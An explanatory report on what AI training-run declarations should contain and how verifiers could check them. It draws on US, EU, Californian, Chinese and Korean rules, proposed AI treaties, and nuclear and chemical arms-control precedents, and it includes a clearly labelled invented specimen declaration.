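# What a declaration of an AI training run should contain

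## What is a training-run declaration and what is it for?

A training-run declaration is a formal statement by an AI developer to a government or a treaty body about a large training run. It typically covers the amount of computation, the machines and their location, the dates, the data, the design of the model and what the model can do. A verifier, which may be a regulator, another state or an international inspectorate, has the right to check these facts. A company that posts the same figures on its blog has not made a declaration, because the blog's readers have no right to check them.

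Without declarations, governments know little about the AI models that companies are training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are made, particularly models that companies use only in-house. Belfield (2025) writes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that until about 2024, a state would first hear of a powerful new model when the company announced it.

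Regulators also need declarations to apply their own rules. Many of those rules take effect above a set amount of training computation, so regulators need to know a run's total. Computation serves as a proxy for danger, which nobody can yet measure well. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might be based on international approval of a safety case (a developer's structured argument that its system is safe), but it uses thresholds of pre-training computation because AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that approach.

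A declaration does not prove that its contents are true. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, states that self-reporting does not replace external oversight.

### The quantities on the form

A training run is the computation in which a model learns from data. Developers first pre-train the model on enormous amounts of varied material to give it a broad base. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Bengio and colleagues say pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. They also report that since January 2025 gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a declaration limited to pre-training would leave out a growing source of those gains.

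The processors specialised for this work are called AI chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, explains that Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are designed more narrowly, for the large matrix operations that make up most of a training run.

Training computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A total in FLOP is a quantity, while a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is a rate. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats the two as a stock and a flow. Writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either one, so a form that asked for "FLOPS" without explanation would collect some wrong answers. "Compute" is equally ambiguous, since it can mean the hardware as well as the calculations.

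No large run reaches the theoretical peak speed of its chips, because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves. Chip-hours measure machine time as the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were available or used.

Two more counts, tokens and parameters, describe the training data and the model. A token is the small unit in which developers count text, often a piece of a word. USCC gives the example of "unbelievable" split into three tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A mixture-of-experts model uses only the relevant parts of its network for each input, so most of its parameters are unused for any given token. Those that are used are called active parameters, and *UberWeb* (2026) counts these when estimating how much computation such a model took to train. A developer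 who truthfully declared only the total number of parameters could therefore still badly mislead the verifier about the amount of computation.

### A specimen declaration

The declaration below is invented, as are the company, site and model it describes. It provides a concrete example for discussing each candidate item.

| Item | Declared value (invented) |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 100,000, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
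| Location | One site |
| Duration | 90 days |
| Utilisation | 40% |
| Total training compute | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Active parameters | 10¹² |
| Training tokens | 5.2 × 10¹³ |
| Electrical power of the site | About 140 MW |

The specimen's figures are realistic. Its chip resembles Nvidia's H100, which Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, lists at 989 trillion FLOP per second. Parshall estimates about 1 kilowatt for each H100, including the rest of the server, plus another 30 to 110% for cooling, so 140 MW for the whole site is toward the low end of the expected range. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and the specimen is a few times larger than that. Its chip count is, if anything, small: *The Cost and Network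 Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs working for several months.

There is no line for what the tokens contain or for what the finished model can do. Neither reduces to a single number.

### Notice before the run, report after it

A developer could file the specimen declaration before the run, as a notice in which the figures of 90 days and 40% are forecasts, or after it, as a report in which they are measurements that should match the logs.

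Belfield argues for the notice, which would give the expected dates and compute, a description of the pre-training data, the model's expected capability and the risk thresholds it might approach, and the cluster's location, ownership, energy source and total computing power. It would also cover the developer's plans for monitoring the model during training, for security, and for internal and external testing, including how many weeks testers will get. Much of the notice's value comes from its lead time, which a report made after the model exists can't provide. With advance notice, testers can keep people free for the week when training ends, and a national cyber agency can help protect the cluster during the run.

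A declaration can also be a condition for getting computing power. Under the scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, developers would notify their host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power would verify the notification before giving developers access.

The report is evidence of what has happened, so the verifier can use it to hold the developer to the notice. For example, the verifier can check whether the run used the compute that the developer forecast and whether the named testers got the weeks of testing the notice promised. Belfield adds a check that works within a single filing. Given the scaling laws (observed regularities that link a model's performance to its size, data and compute), a run's duration, compute, dataset size and expected capability should be in some proportion to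 one another, so inconsistent figures call for questions.

Differences between a run's notice and its report are a reason to question the developer, but not yet to accuse it. Belfield concedes that frontier training is not an exact science and that surprises happen mid-run. An honest developer may stop early, add data or lose a week to broken hardware. A verifier must therefore decide in advance how far a run may drift from its notice before the developer has to amend it. Otherwise every report will differ from its notice somewhere, and comparing them will be of little use.

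### Correctness and completeness

Even if every figure in the specimen is true, the verifier must still check for omissions, because the same developer may have trained a second model at another site and left it off the form. A declaration is correct if what the developer declared is true, and complete if the developer left out nothing that the rules required.

Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) historically began by verifying the correctness of a state's initial report, according to an article in the agency's bulletin. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare, according to a US Department of Energy timeline. Completeness is much harder to verify, and according to the bulletin, inspectors cannot deal with it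 effectively unless the state co-operates closely.

For AI, the most useful breakdown comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who took an IAEA framework as their starting point. They have in mind large-scale use of AI chips, meaning thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they divide the verifier's work into four subgoals:

- **1.A: declared uses are accurate.** The developer did the training it described, and the model came out of that training. The specimen would fail here if the run had lasted 150 days instead of 90.
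- **1.B: declared uses obey the rules.** A developer can describe a run honestly and still break a rule, for instance by openly listing prohibited biological data in the hope that nobody notices.
- **2.A: declared clusters have no undeclared uses.** The 100,000 chips did the declared run and then, perhaps, something else.
- **2.B: there are no undeclared clusters.** No second site exists, and no large collection of chips scattered over many small ones.

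Subgoal 1.A covers whether declarations are correct, and subgoals 2.A and 2.B together cover whether they are complete. Subgoal 1.B assumes a declaration is true and covers whether the declared use follows the rule. If all four subgoals are met, every large use of AI chips is declared accurately and permitted, so the rule has been followed.

This closely resembles nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three things that inspectors try to detect in a state with a comprehensive agreement: diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The second corresponds to 2.A and the third to 2.B.

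Usage varies a little. Parshall uses "completeness" only for whether all the chips are accounted for, and treats the misuse of known chips as a matter of correctness. An older scheme in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) has only two targets, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. The finer division of Baker and colleagues is worth the added complexity because a secret run on a declared cluster and a secret cluster require quite different methods of detection.

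### Why the weakest subgoal decides

A developer who wants to cheat needs only one way through. Baker and colleagues infer that such a developer will pick the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the strength of the whole regime is approximately that of its weakest part:

chance of detection ≈ the smallest of p(1.A), p(1.B), p(2.A) and p(2.B)

Suppose a regime would catch a falsified training record 95% of the time, a forbidden dataset 90%, a secret run on a declared cluster 80%, and a secret cluster 20%. A cheater would build the secret cluster and be caught about 20% of the time, even if the regime spent heavily to raise the 95% to 99%.

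This is a rule of thumb, and Baker and colleagues point out its gaps. Developers weigh more than the risk of getting caught. A hidden data centre is expensive to build, so a developer might choose a riskier but cheaper route. A developer might also split the violation between stolen time on a declared cluster and a modest hidden one, neither large enough to count alone. To guard against splitting, they propose setting the threshold for each subgoal at, say, half the size of the violation that the regime is meant to catch. The rule also assumes that the developer can tell which check is weakest, which a verifier has good reason to hide.

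Most items that could go on a declaration help with 1.A and 1.B. Some help with 2.A, because they supply the figures for compute accounting, the check that declared workloads and idle time add up to all the chip-hours available. The form can do almost nothing directly for 2.B, since a developer who hides a cluster will not declare it, but inspectors can use the form to exclude the declared sites from their search.

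Parshall assumes declared data centres are already dealt with and examines whether records of electricity use across the United States would expose small undeclared groups of 16 or more chips. A group on its own meter is almost always easy to identify, but one behind the meter of a larger business is not directly detectable. In many scenarios, finding a hidden network of such groups would take on the order of 30,000 physical inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace-safety regulator carries out. Adding items to the declaration form would not reduce that number, because past a certain point they only add precision on subgoals the declaration already serves well.

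### Three depths of disclosure

A developer can disclose the same item, such as its training data, at very different levels of detail. The level the rules require affects both how useful the disclosure is to the verifier and how much it burdens the developer, so deciding whether a declaration should include "the data" also means deciding how much detail to require.

Summary figures are the least detailed kind of disclosure, and the specimen declaration contains nothing else. They take minutes to read, and a verifier can check them against each other and against outside evidence such as satellite pictures. But a developer who invents one number can invent the others to match.

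Supporting records are more detailed: job logs, electricity readings, records of how busy the chips were, and interim results saved during training. They are harder to forge convincingly because there are so many of them and because different people and machines produced them during the run. They also reveal more about the developer, including how it organises its work.

The deepest layer of a declaration is sealed material, which consists of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up most of its parameters), the training code and the training data. Baker and colleagues would include all three in declarations of use. These files are the core of a company's intellectual property, so under the proposal the verifier never sees them. The developer first hands over a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of each file, which makes any later change to the file detectable. When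 the verifier wants to test something, the developer brings the file to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have inspected. The test might be a partial re-execution, which repeats a sample of the training. It runs on the cluster, and only the verdict leaves.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this for the traffic in and out of a data centre, aimed at subgoals 1.A and 2.A. A device on the cables fingerprints everything that passes, the verifier keeps only the fingerprints, and the developer must later produce whichever originals the verifier picks. By the paper's calculation, 3,200 such challenges, chosen at random, would be enough to expose with 96% confidence a developer who misreported one record in a thousand, however much traffic there was.

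A fingerprint shows that a file has not changed since the developer committed to it, but not that the file was genuine to begin with. The test in the trusted cluster is meant to check that, and it is the least mature part of the scheme. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things still to be built. Some recent chips offer a substitute called Confidential Computing, a hardware feature meant to let two parties run an agreed program on their data without revealing it to each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would hold against every state-level attacker. It may still be good enough for a domestic regulator checking a domestic company. But between rival states, a developer would be entrusting its most valuable files to protection that the other side might be able to break.

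## What have governments asked developers to report?

The United States wrote two detailed reporting rules for training runs in 2024 and adopted neither. The European Union has since put a longer list of reporting requirements into force. California's law, which other states have used as a model, requires developers to explain how they manage risk but requires very little information about the training run itself.

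### The two American proposals of 2024

Both proposals carried out an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, should report on their foreign customers. Under section 7.308 of the draft, a cloud company would file within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's purchase could result in the training of a large model useful for malicious hacking. The report had four items on the run:

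- the estimated number of operations;
- the expected start and completion dates;
- training practices, including the model of AI chip;
- cybersecurity, meaning the policies that protect the trained weights and any serious breach in the past four years.

More of the form was about the customer's identity than about the training run. Cloud companies would have reported the customer's name, ultimate owners, address, means of payment and IP addresses, along with the place the training request came from.

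Unusually, this proposal has the cloud company file the declaration rather than the developer. The cloud company has its own records of which chips a customer rented and for how long, so a developer who wanted to understate a run would have had to deceive its supplier as well as the government. The number of operations is harder for a supplier to know because it depends on utilisation, so the draft asked only for an estimate. The filer also had to certify that the report was "true, correct, and complete", or face a civil penalty of up to the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. For the specimen run of 216 million chip-hours, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the maximum penalty would be about $860 million.

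The proposal had large gaps, though, because it did not cover American customers or any developer with its own data centre. Commerce also left the technical definition of a reportable model to later interpretive rules. But if changes made after a run started gave the cloud company reason to think that the model would qualify after all, the duty to report would begin then.

The second proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), put the duty on American developers and owners of computing clusters. It covered any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, and the acquisition or possession of any cluster with fast internal networking (over 300 gigabits per second) and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. The specimen run would be reportable because it uses three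 times the threshold number of operations. Its cluster of 100,000 chips, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, has a peak of exactly 10²⁰, so on those figures the owner would not have had to report the cluster unless it had at least one more chip.

Companies over either line would email the bureau every quarter, listing qualifying activities planned for the next six months. The email itself could be very short. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify one. The questions had to cover the following topics:

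- current and planned training activities, and how the company protects them from sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they are protected;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or help with something dangerous;
- anything else bearing on safety, reliability or national security.

That last topic left the bureau free to ask for almost anything. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the rule's wording, under which questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics, gave the bureau extremely broad powers to gather information. A fixed form would have been easier for companies to prepare for, but an open one lets a regulator update its questions, which may be out of date within a year.

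Because the filing dates were fixed, companies would also not always have had to give six months' notice. A company that decided on 16 April to start a run on 1 May would not have had to report it until 15 July, when a 90-day run would have had only about two weeks left.

The bureau closed one possible loophole and perhaps left another open. It specified that a multiplication followed by an addition, which chips often perform as a single step, counts as two operations, so a developer could not halve its total by counting them as one. It also defined training to include refinement after pre-training, but the threshold applied to a "training run", and the rule did not say to add together several runs on the same model. Under a literal reading, a model that took 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations to pre-train and as many again to refine might never have reached the threshold.

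Commerce never turned either proposal into a final rule. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, as Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* records. Before that, the government collected one set of answers through a mandatory survey, which the bureau sent on 26 January 2024 to companies that it believed were developing or planning such models. The bureau used its powers under the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial readiness for national defence. Outsiders can conclude from the survey that compulsory declaration was feasible for a handful of companies, but they can't judge how good the declarations were because the answers were confidential.

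### The European duties in force

The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they trained it. Under Annex XI, the provider's technical documentation must include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training process and its main design choices, the data and their sources, the computational resources, the training time and the energy consumption. Providers of the most powerful models must also include their evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing.

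Such an annex leaves a lot of room for vague answers. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these providers, turns it into boxes that specify how precise the answers must be. Three columns of crosses show who may see each item: the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises such models), national authorities, or companies that build products on the model. If the specimen's developer filled in the form, the three readers would get the following.

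| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Nothing |
| Training time | 90 days, and 9 × 10⁶ chip-days by type of chip | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training tokens | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹³ | Nothing |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | The same range |
| Energy | 3.0 × 10⁵ MWh | 3.0 × 10⁵ MWh | Nothing |
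| Architecture | About 20 words | About 20 words | About 20 words |

The AI Office can estimate utilisation from the figures in its column, although the form has no box for it. Nine million chip-days at the specimen's peak speed would give 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a total of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP implies a utilisation of 40%. An implied figure of 95% would be a reason to call the developer. Rounding limits the precision of this check, because the form requires only one significant figure for chip-days. A developer who enters 1 × 10⁷ might have used anything from 9.5 million to nearly 15 million.

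The form has a box for total parameters but not for active parameters, which are needed to estimate compute. It records how long training took but not when it began or ended, or where it took place, so the AI Office could not use the form alone to work out which data centre to look up and for which months. A provider that rents its machines may also write "N/A" for energy if its supplier withholds the necessary information.

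One item, "model authenticity", goes slightly beyond summary figures. Providers give evidence such as a secure hash, which commits them to the released files. But providers who offer a model only as an online service can give a web address instead, which does not commit them to any particular files. The form does not require hashes of the training data, code or interim results.

Most of the form also stays in the provider's files until somebody requests it. Companies building on the model should get their part without asking. The AI Office must request its part, state a legal basis and a purpose, and ask only for items strictly necessary for its task. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Confidentiality rules cover whatever a provider hands over, so outsiders have little chance of seeing how well the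 form works.

The EU does require one filing that providers must make without being asked. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market, once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the provider learns that it will. The specimen run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its third day. A run that uses 100,000 chips for 90 days has to be planned, so its developer would know well before the start that it would pass the threshold, and the two weeks would run from then. The notification can therefore serve as advance notice, although it need only contain enough to show that the model meets the condition. The Commission has separate guidance on how to estimate the compute.

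### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later refinement, but does not require developers to report the total. A developer releasing a new model must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a framework describing how they manage such risks, including how they secure unreleased weights.

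Some of the information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Most disclosure rules miss these risks because the rules take effect when a model is released. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

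*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. The report says SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity.

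California deliberately doesn't ask for a compute figure because it would be of little use to emergency planners. But this means the state has to trust developers to determine whether they meet the threshold, and it learns that a developer is covered only when the developer starts to comply. A company that trained a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but privately recorded 0.9 × 10²⁶ would file nothing, and the state would have no figure to question. Requiring developers somewhat below the threshold to report their totals would narrow this gap. The EU's threshold, which is ten times lower, has a similar effect for the models it covers.

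### China and South Korea

China bases its filing duties on the service offered to the public. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company offering a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The algorithm filing covers the provider's name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The requirement does not depend on compute, so a small public chatbot may need a filing while a far larger model that a company trains and keeps in-house does not. A verifier concerned with large runs would want nearly the opposite, but the rule suits a regulator whose main concern is what the public reads.

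South Korea's approach is closer to those of the United States and Europe. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the decree that implements it uses 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute as a criterion for the Act's safety duties. Covered developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's life, run a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. As in California, training compute is used to determine who must report, and the reports are about risk.

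### Washington since the revocation

The federal government has returned to the subject, at first through voluntary and mostly private arrangements. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Officials and the leading companies agreed on a framework for those reviews in August, but the government kept it private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish it. The participating companies may well be reporting more to the government than any published rule has required, but outsiders can't compare the items they report with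 those rules.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed an accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the deadlines they accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these steps is a declaration about a training run. An auditor inside the company could check such a declaration, but the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

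Congress has produced many bills but no statute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Jay Obernolte introduced one of the main proposals, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version without him as a formal sponsor. The July bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any substantial later modification (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*). This closes the gap that the 2024 rule may have left between pre-training and refinement. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the bill, every developer past the compute threshold would have to submit transparency and incident reports. Among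 those developers, spending on AI development rather than compute determines which fall into the higher tiers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier models that existed by December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. It and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations for verification, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to a declaration of what goes into a model. It would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require developers to state limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or of the inputs to development, and to stay within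 them. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

A newer candidate item is AI's role in building the next model. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make developers disclose this to the US government. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the same federal centre to monitor how AI systems autonomously research and develop their successors.

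The case for this item is that the figures on the specimen form would not show a shift from human to automated research. A team of human researchers and a largely automated laboratory could report runs with identical compute, chips and dates, even though the automated laboratory might have its next model ready much sooner. AI's contribution is harder to measure than compute, which has a defined unit in FLOP. A developer could express that contribution as a share of code written, of experiments run or of research decisions taken, and get three very different answers. A regulator would have to choose a measure before it could compare companies, let alone check their figures.

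### Which items recur, and who can check them

The table compares the two abandoned American proposals with the EU form and California's law. The EU column shows what the AI Office may request.

| Item | US cloud rule, January 2024 (proposed) | US quarterly rule, September 2024 (proposed) | EU form (in use) | California SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Estimated operations | Threshold only; further questions possible | Two significant figures | Threshold only |
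| Chips | Model of chip | Total computing power of large clusters | Chip-days by type | No |
| Location of the machines | No | Yes, for large clusters | No | No |
| Dates | Expected start and completion | Plans for the next six months | Duration and release dates | Release date |
| Training data | No | No | Amount, type, origin and processing | No |
| Architecture and size | No | No | Short description and total parameters | No |
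| Energy | No | No | Megawatt-hours | No |
| Security of weights | Policies and past breaches | Physical and cyber protection | No | Part of the published framework |
| Test or risk results | No | Red-team results | Not on the form, but in Annex XI for the most powerful models | Summaries, from large developers |

Compute is a trigger in every column, but only the cloud rule and the EU form list a compute figure among the items to report. Every column includes some kind of date. Security and risk results are the next most common items, which fits the interests of governments worried about stolen weights or biological weapons. Training data, architecture and energy appear only in the EU form. Location appears only in the September 2024 proposal, under the part of the executive order that required owners to report where their large clusters were. No column includes utilisation, active parameters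 or supporting records such as job logs.

Governments have stronger powers to check the answers than the items they ask for might suggest. The Defense Production Act, the basis for the September proposal, authorises the President to inspect books, records and premises and to take sworn testimony. In the EU, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving incorrect or misleading information. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a run of this size.

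None of the four rules sets out how an official should test a declared total against evidence that the developer did not supply. The cloud rule came closest, because the supplier's billing records exist whether or not the customer is honest. The September proposal would also have helped, by making owners report large clusters even if they had no qualifying run to declare. An official with that list could have asked what a cluster was doing in a quarter for which its owner reported no training. The EU form gives the AI Office far more detail about each declared model, but no list of machines to help it look for undeclared ones.

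## What would an international agreement require, and what do older treaties show?

Negotiators of an international agreement have to settle its rules before they design the declaration form, because the rules determine which facts a verifier needs. Two nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow illustrate this. START I, signed in 1991, counted every missile as carrying the maximum number of warheads for its type. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that checking compliance with this rule relied heavily on telemetry, the technical data a missile sends back during a flight test. New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile. Inspectors could check that number by looking at the missile, so the main reason for demanding telemetry disappeared.

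An AI treaty's rules also determine what its verifier needs. If the treaty caps training compute, the verifier needs a trustworthy total of the compute used. A ban on certain training data would require access to the data, and a ban on certain training methods would require access to the code. Three proposals from 2025 start from different rules, and they would require very different things from developers.

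### Three proposals

Belfield's proposal is the lightest. It builds on a commitment sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to assess the risks of their models before and during training, and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the details they could not publish. Its eight items are those of the advance notice described earlier: dates, compute, data, expected capability, monitoring plans, clusters, security and testing. The description of the data could include, for example, the amount of biological sequence data and how the company guards against tampering.

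Some items have a public version and a fuller private one. For example, a company might tell the public only that it considers its security adequate, but tell the government which of the five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, it has reached.

Belfield's list leaves out the training code, the data themselves, chip serial numbers and inspections. These omissions make sense for a voluntary scheme meant mainly to keep governments aware of what is coming. A home government that doubts an answer can pass a law and send officials to the company, but a rival government can't, so the list would give it little reassurance.

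*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty between rivals, meant to stop everyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone can do it safely. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training above 10²³ FLOP on models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval. The specimen run is about 310 times over the limit, so it would be illegal even if it were declared.

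Before a run that needs approval, the state must give a new international technical body all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Officials examine the code and data under supervision, at the training site or through a secure system, and can ask for more documents. American and Chinese inspectors must then be physically present and must each approve the run in writing. Once it starts, the technical body can request checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and the final model, and it can order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour. The developer may make small changes to the procedure that the body has approved in advance, but must report each one.

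The draft requires code because of a second rule, which restricts research into more efficient training methods and limits runs that need approval to techniques on an approved list. Inspectors have to read the code because a FLOP total doesn't show whether the developer used an old algorithm or a forbidden new one.

States would also declare their computing hardware. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would submit a register giving the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of these chips and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

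The register matters because a large cluster could finish a banned run between two inspections. At 40% utilisation, the specimen's cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about four minutes and the forbidden 10²⁴ in about seven hours. The draft therefore provides for continuous verification at declared sites, which might combine resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements, declarations of each workload and reruns of some workloads to check those declarations. The draft allows smaller groups of chips outside the register because sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

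The list of required contents omits expected capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. The technical body they propose would test models after training and use the results to revise the thresholds.

Two parts of the draft would need more work. First, one article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, while another denies states access to models they did not train. Negotiators would have to decide which article prevails when the body holds a rival's checkpoint. Second, the draft requires consensus in the executive council for a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. Under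 the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it.

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, took up a more general problem. They ask how one state could check almost any rule about AI training in another state's data centres, even when the models are military secrets. Their scheme uses three things:

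- **The training plan** contains the data, the algorithms, the settings the developer chose and the model's starting weights. Anyone who had the full plan could reproduce the model, apart from small differences caused by the hardware.
- **The training transcript** is the complete record of the run, including the weights as they developed.
- **The proof of training** is evidence sufficient to show that this transcript produced this model.

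The rival state never reads any of this material. Equipment in the developer's data centre produces commitments as the run proceeds, and software later tests the originals in a neutral data centre, which works like the trusted cluster described earlier. If the software can't settle a question, a human assessor can examine agreed parts of the material and send out a single bit for each judgement, meaning either "complies" or "does not comply". Because assessors will remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues consider restricting them afterwards, with measures from a ban on working for AI companies to years of living in isolation. They concede that the harshest measures would be unworkable in most cases.

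They also compare when a verifier could make these checks. Checking the plan before training can prevent a forbidden run, especially if the chips stay locked until the verifier issues a licence. Checks during training can catch a dangerous ability as it emerges, but they have to be automatic and use few resources because they run many times. Checks after training can use nearly all the evidence, but by then the forbidden model may already exist.

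The scheme sets no compute threshold and no standard form, because both depend on the rule that states agree on. It also can't detect data centres hidden by a state, so Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence services to find them. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

A blunter rule would need a much shorter declaration. States could agree to connect their chips in ways that make very large models slow and expensive to train. Inspectors would then check how the chips were connected and learn nothing else about what they were doing. But the restriction would also slow many lawful uses of the same chips.

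### What older treaties make states declare

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, in force since 1997 and administered by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), requires the most detailed declarations of any arms control treaty that covers private industry. A new member has 30 days to declare the precise location, total quantity and detailed inventory of its chemical weapons. It must then give inspectors immediate access to the weapons, and may move them only to a destruction plant. Inspectors can therefore check the inventory while the weapons are still at their declared location.

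Civilian chemicals are a closer parallel to AI because most of their uses are lawful. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts them into three schedules by risk. For Schedule 2, the middle group, a state must declare any plant site that handles more than a set annual quantity, and sites that handle more than ten times that quantity are subject to routine inspection.

| Schedule 2 chemical | Declare the site above | Inspect the site above |
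|---|---|---|
| Chemicals marked with an asterisk in part A | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other chemicals in part A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Chemicals in part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

When the threshold for declarations is lower than the threshold for inspections, inspectors know about sites that are approaching the higher one. An AI agreement could narrow the gap in California's law in the same way, by requiring declarations from 10²⁵ FLOP and inspections from 10²⁶. A company above the inspection threshold would have to understate its total by more than a factor of ten to stay off the verifier's list.

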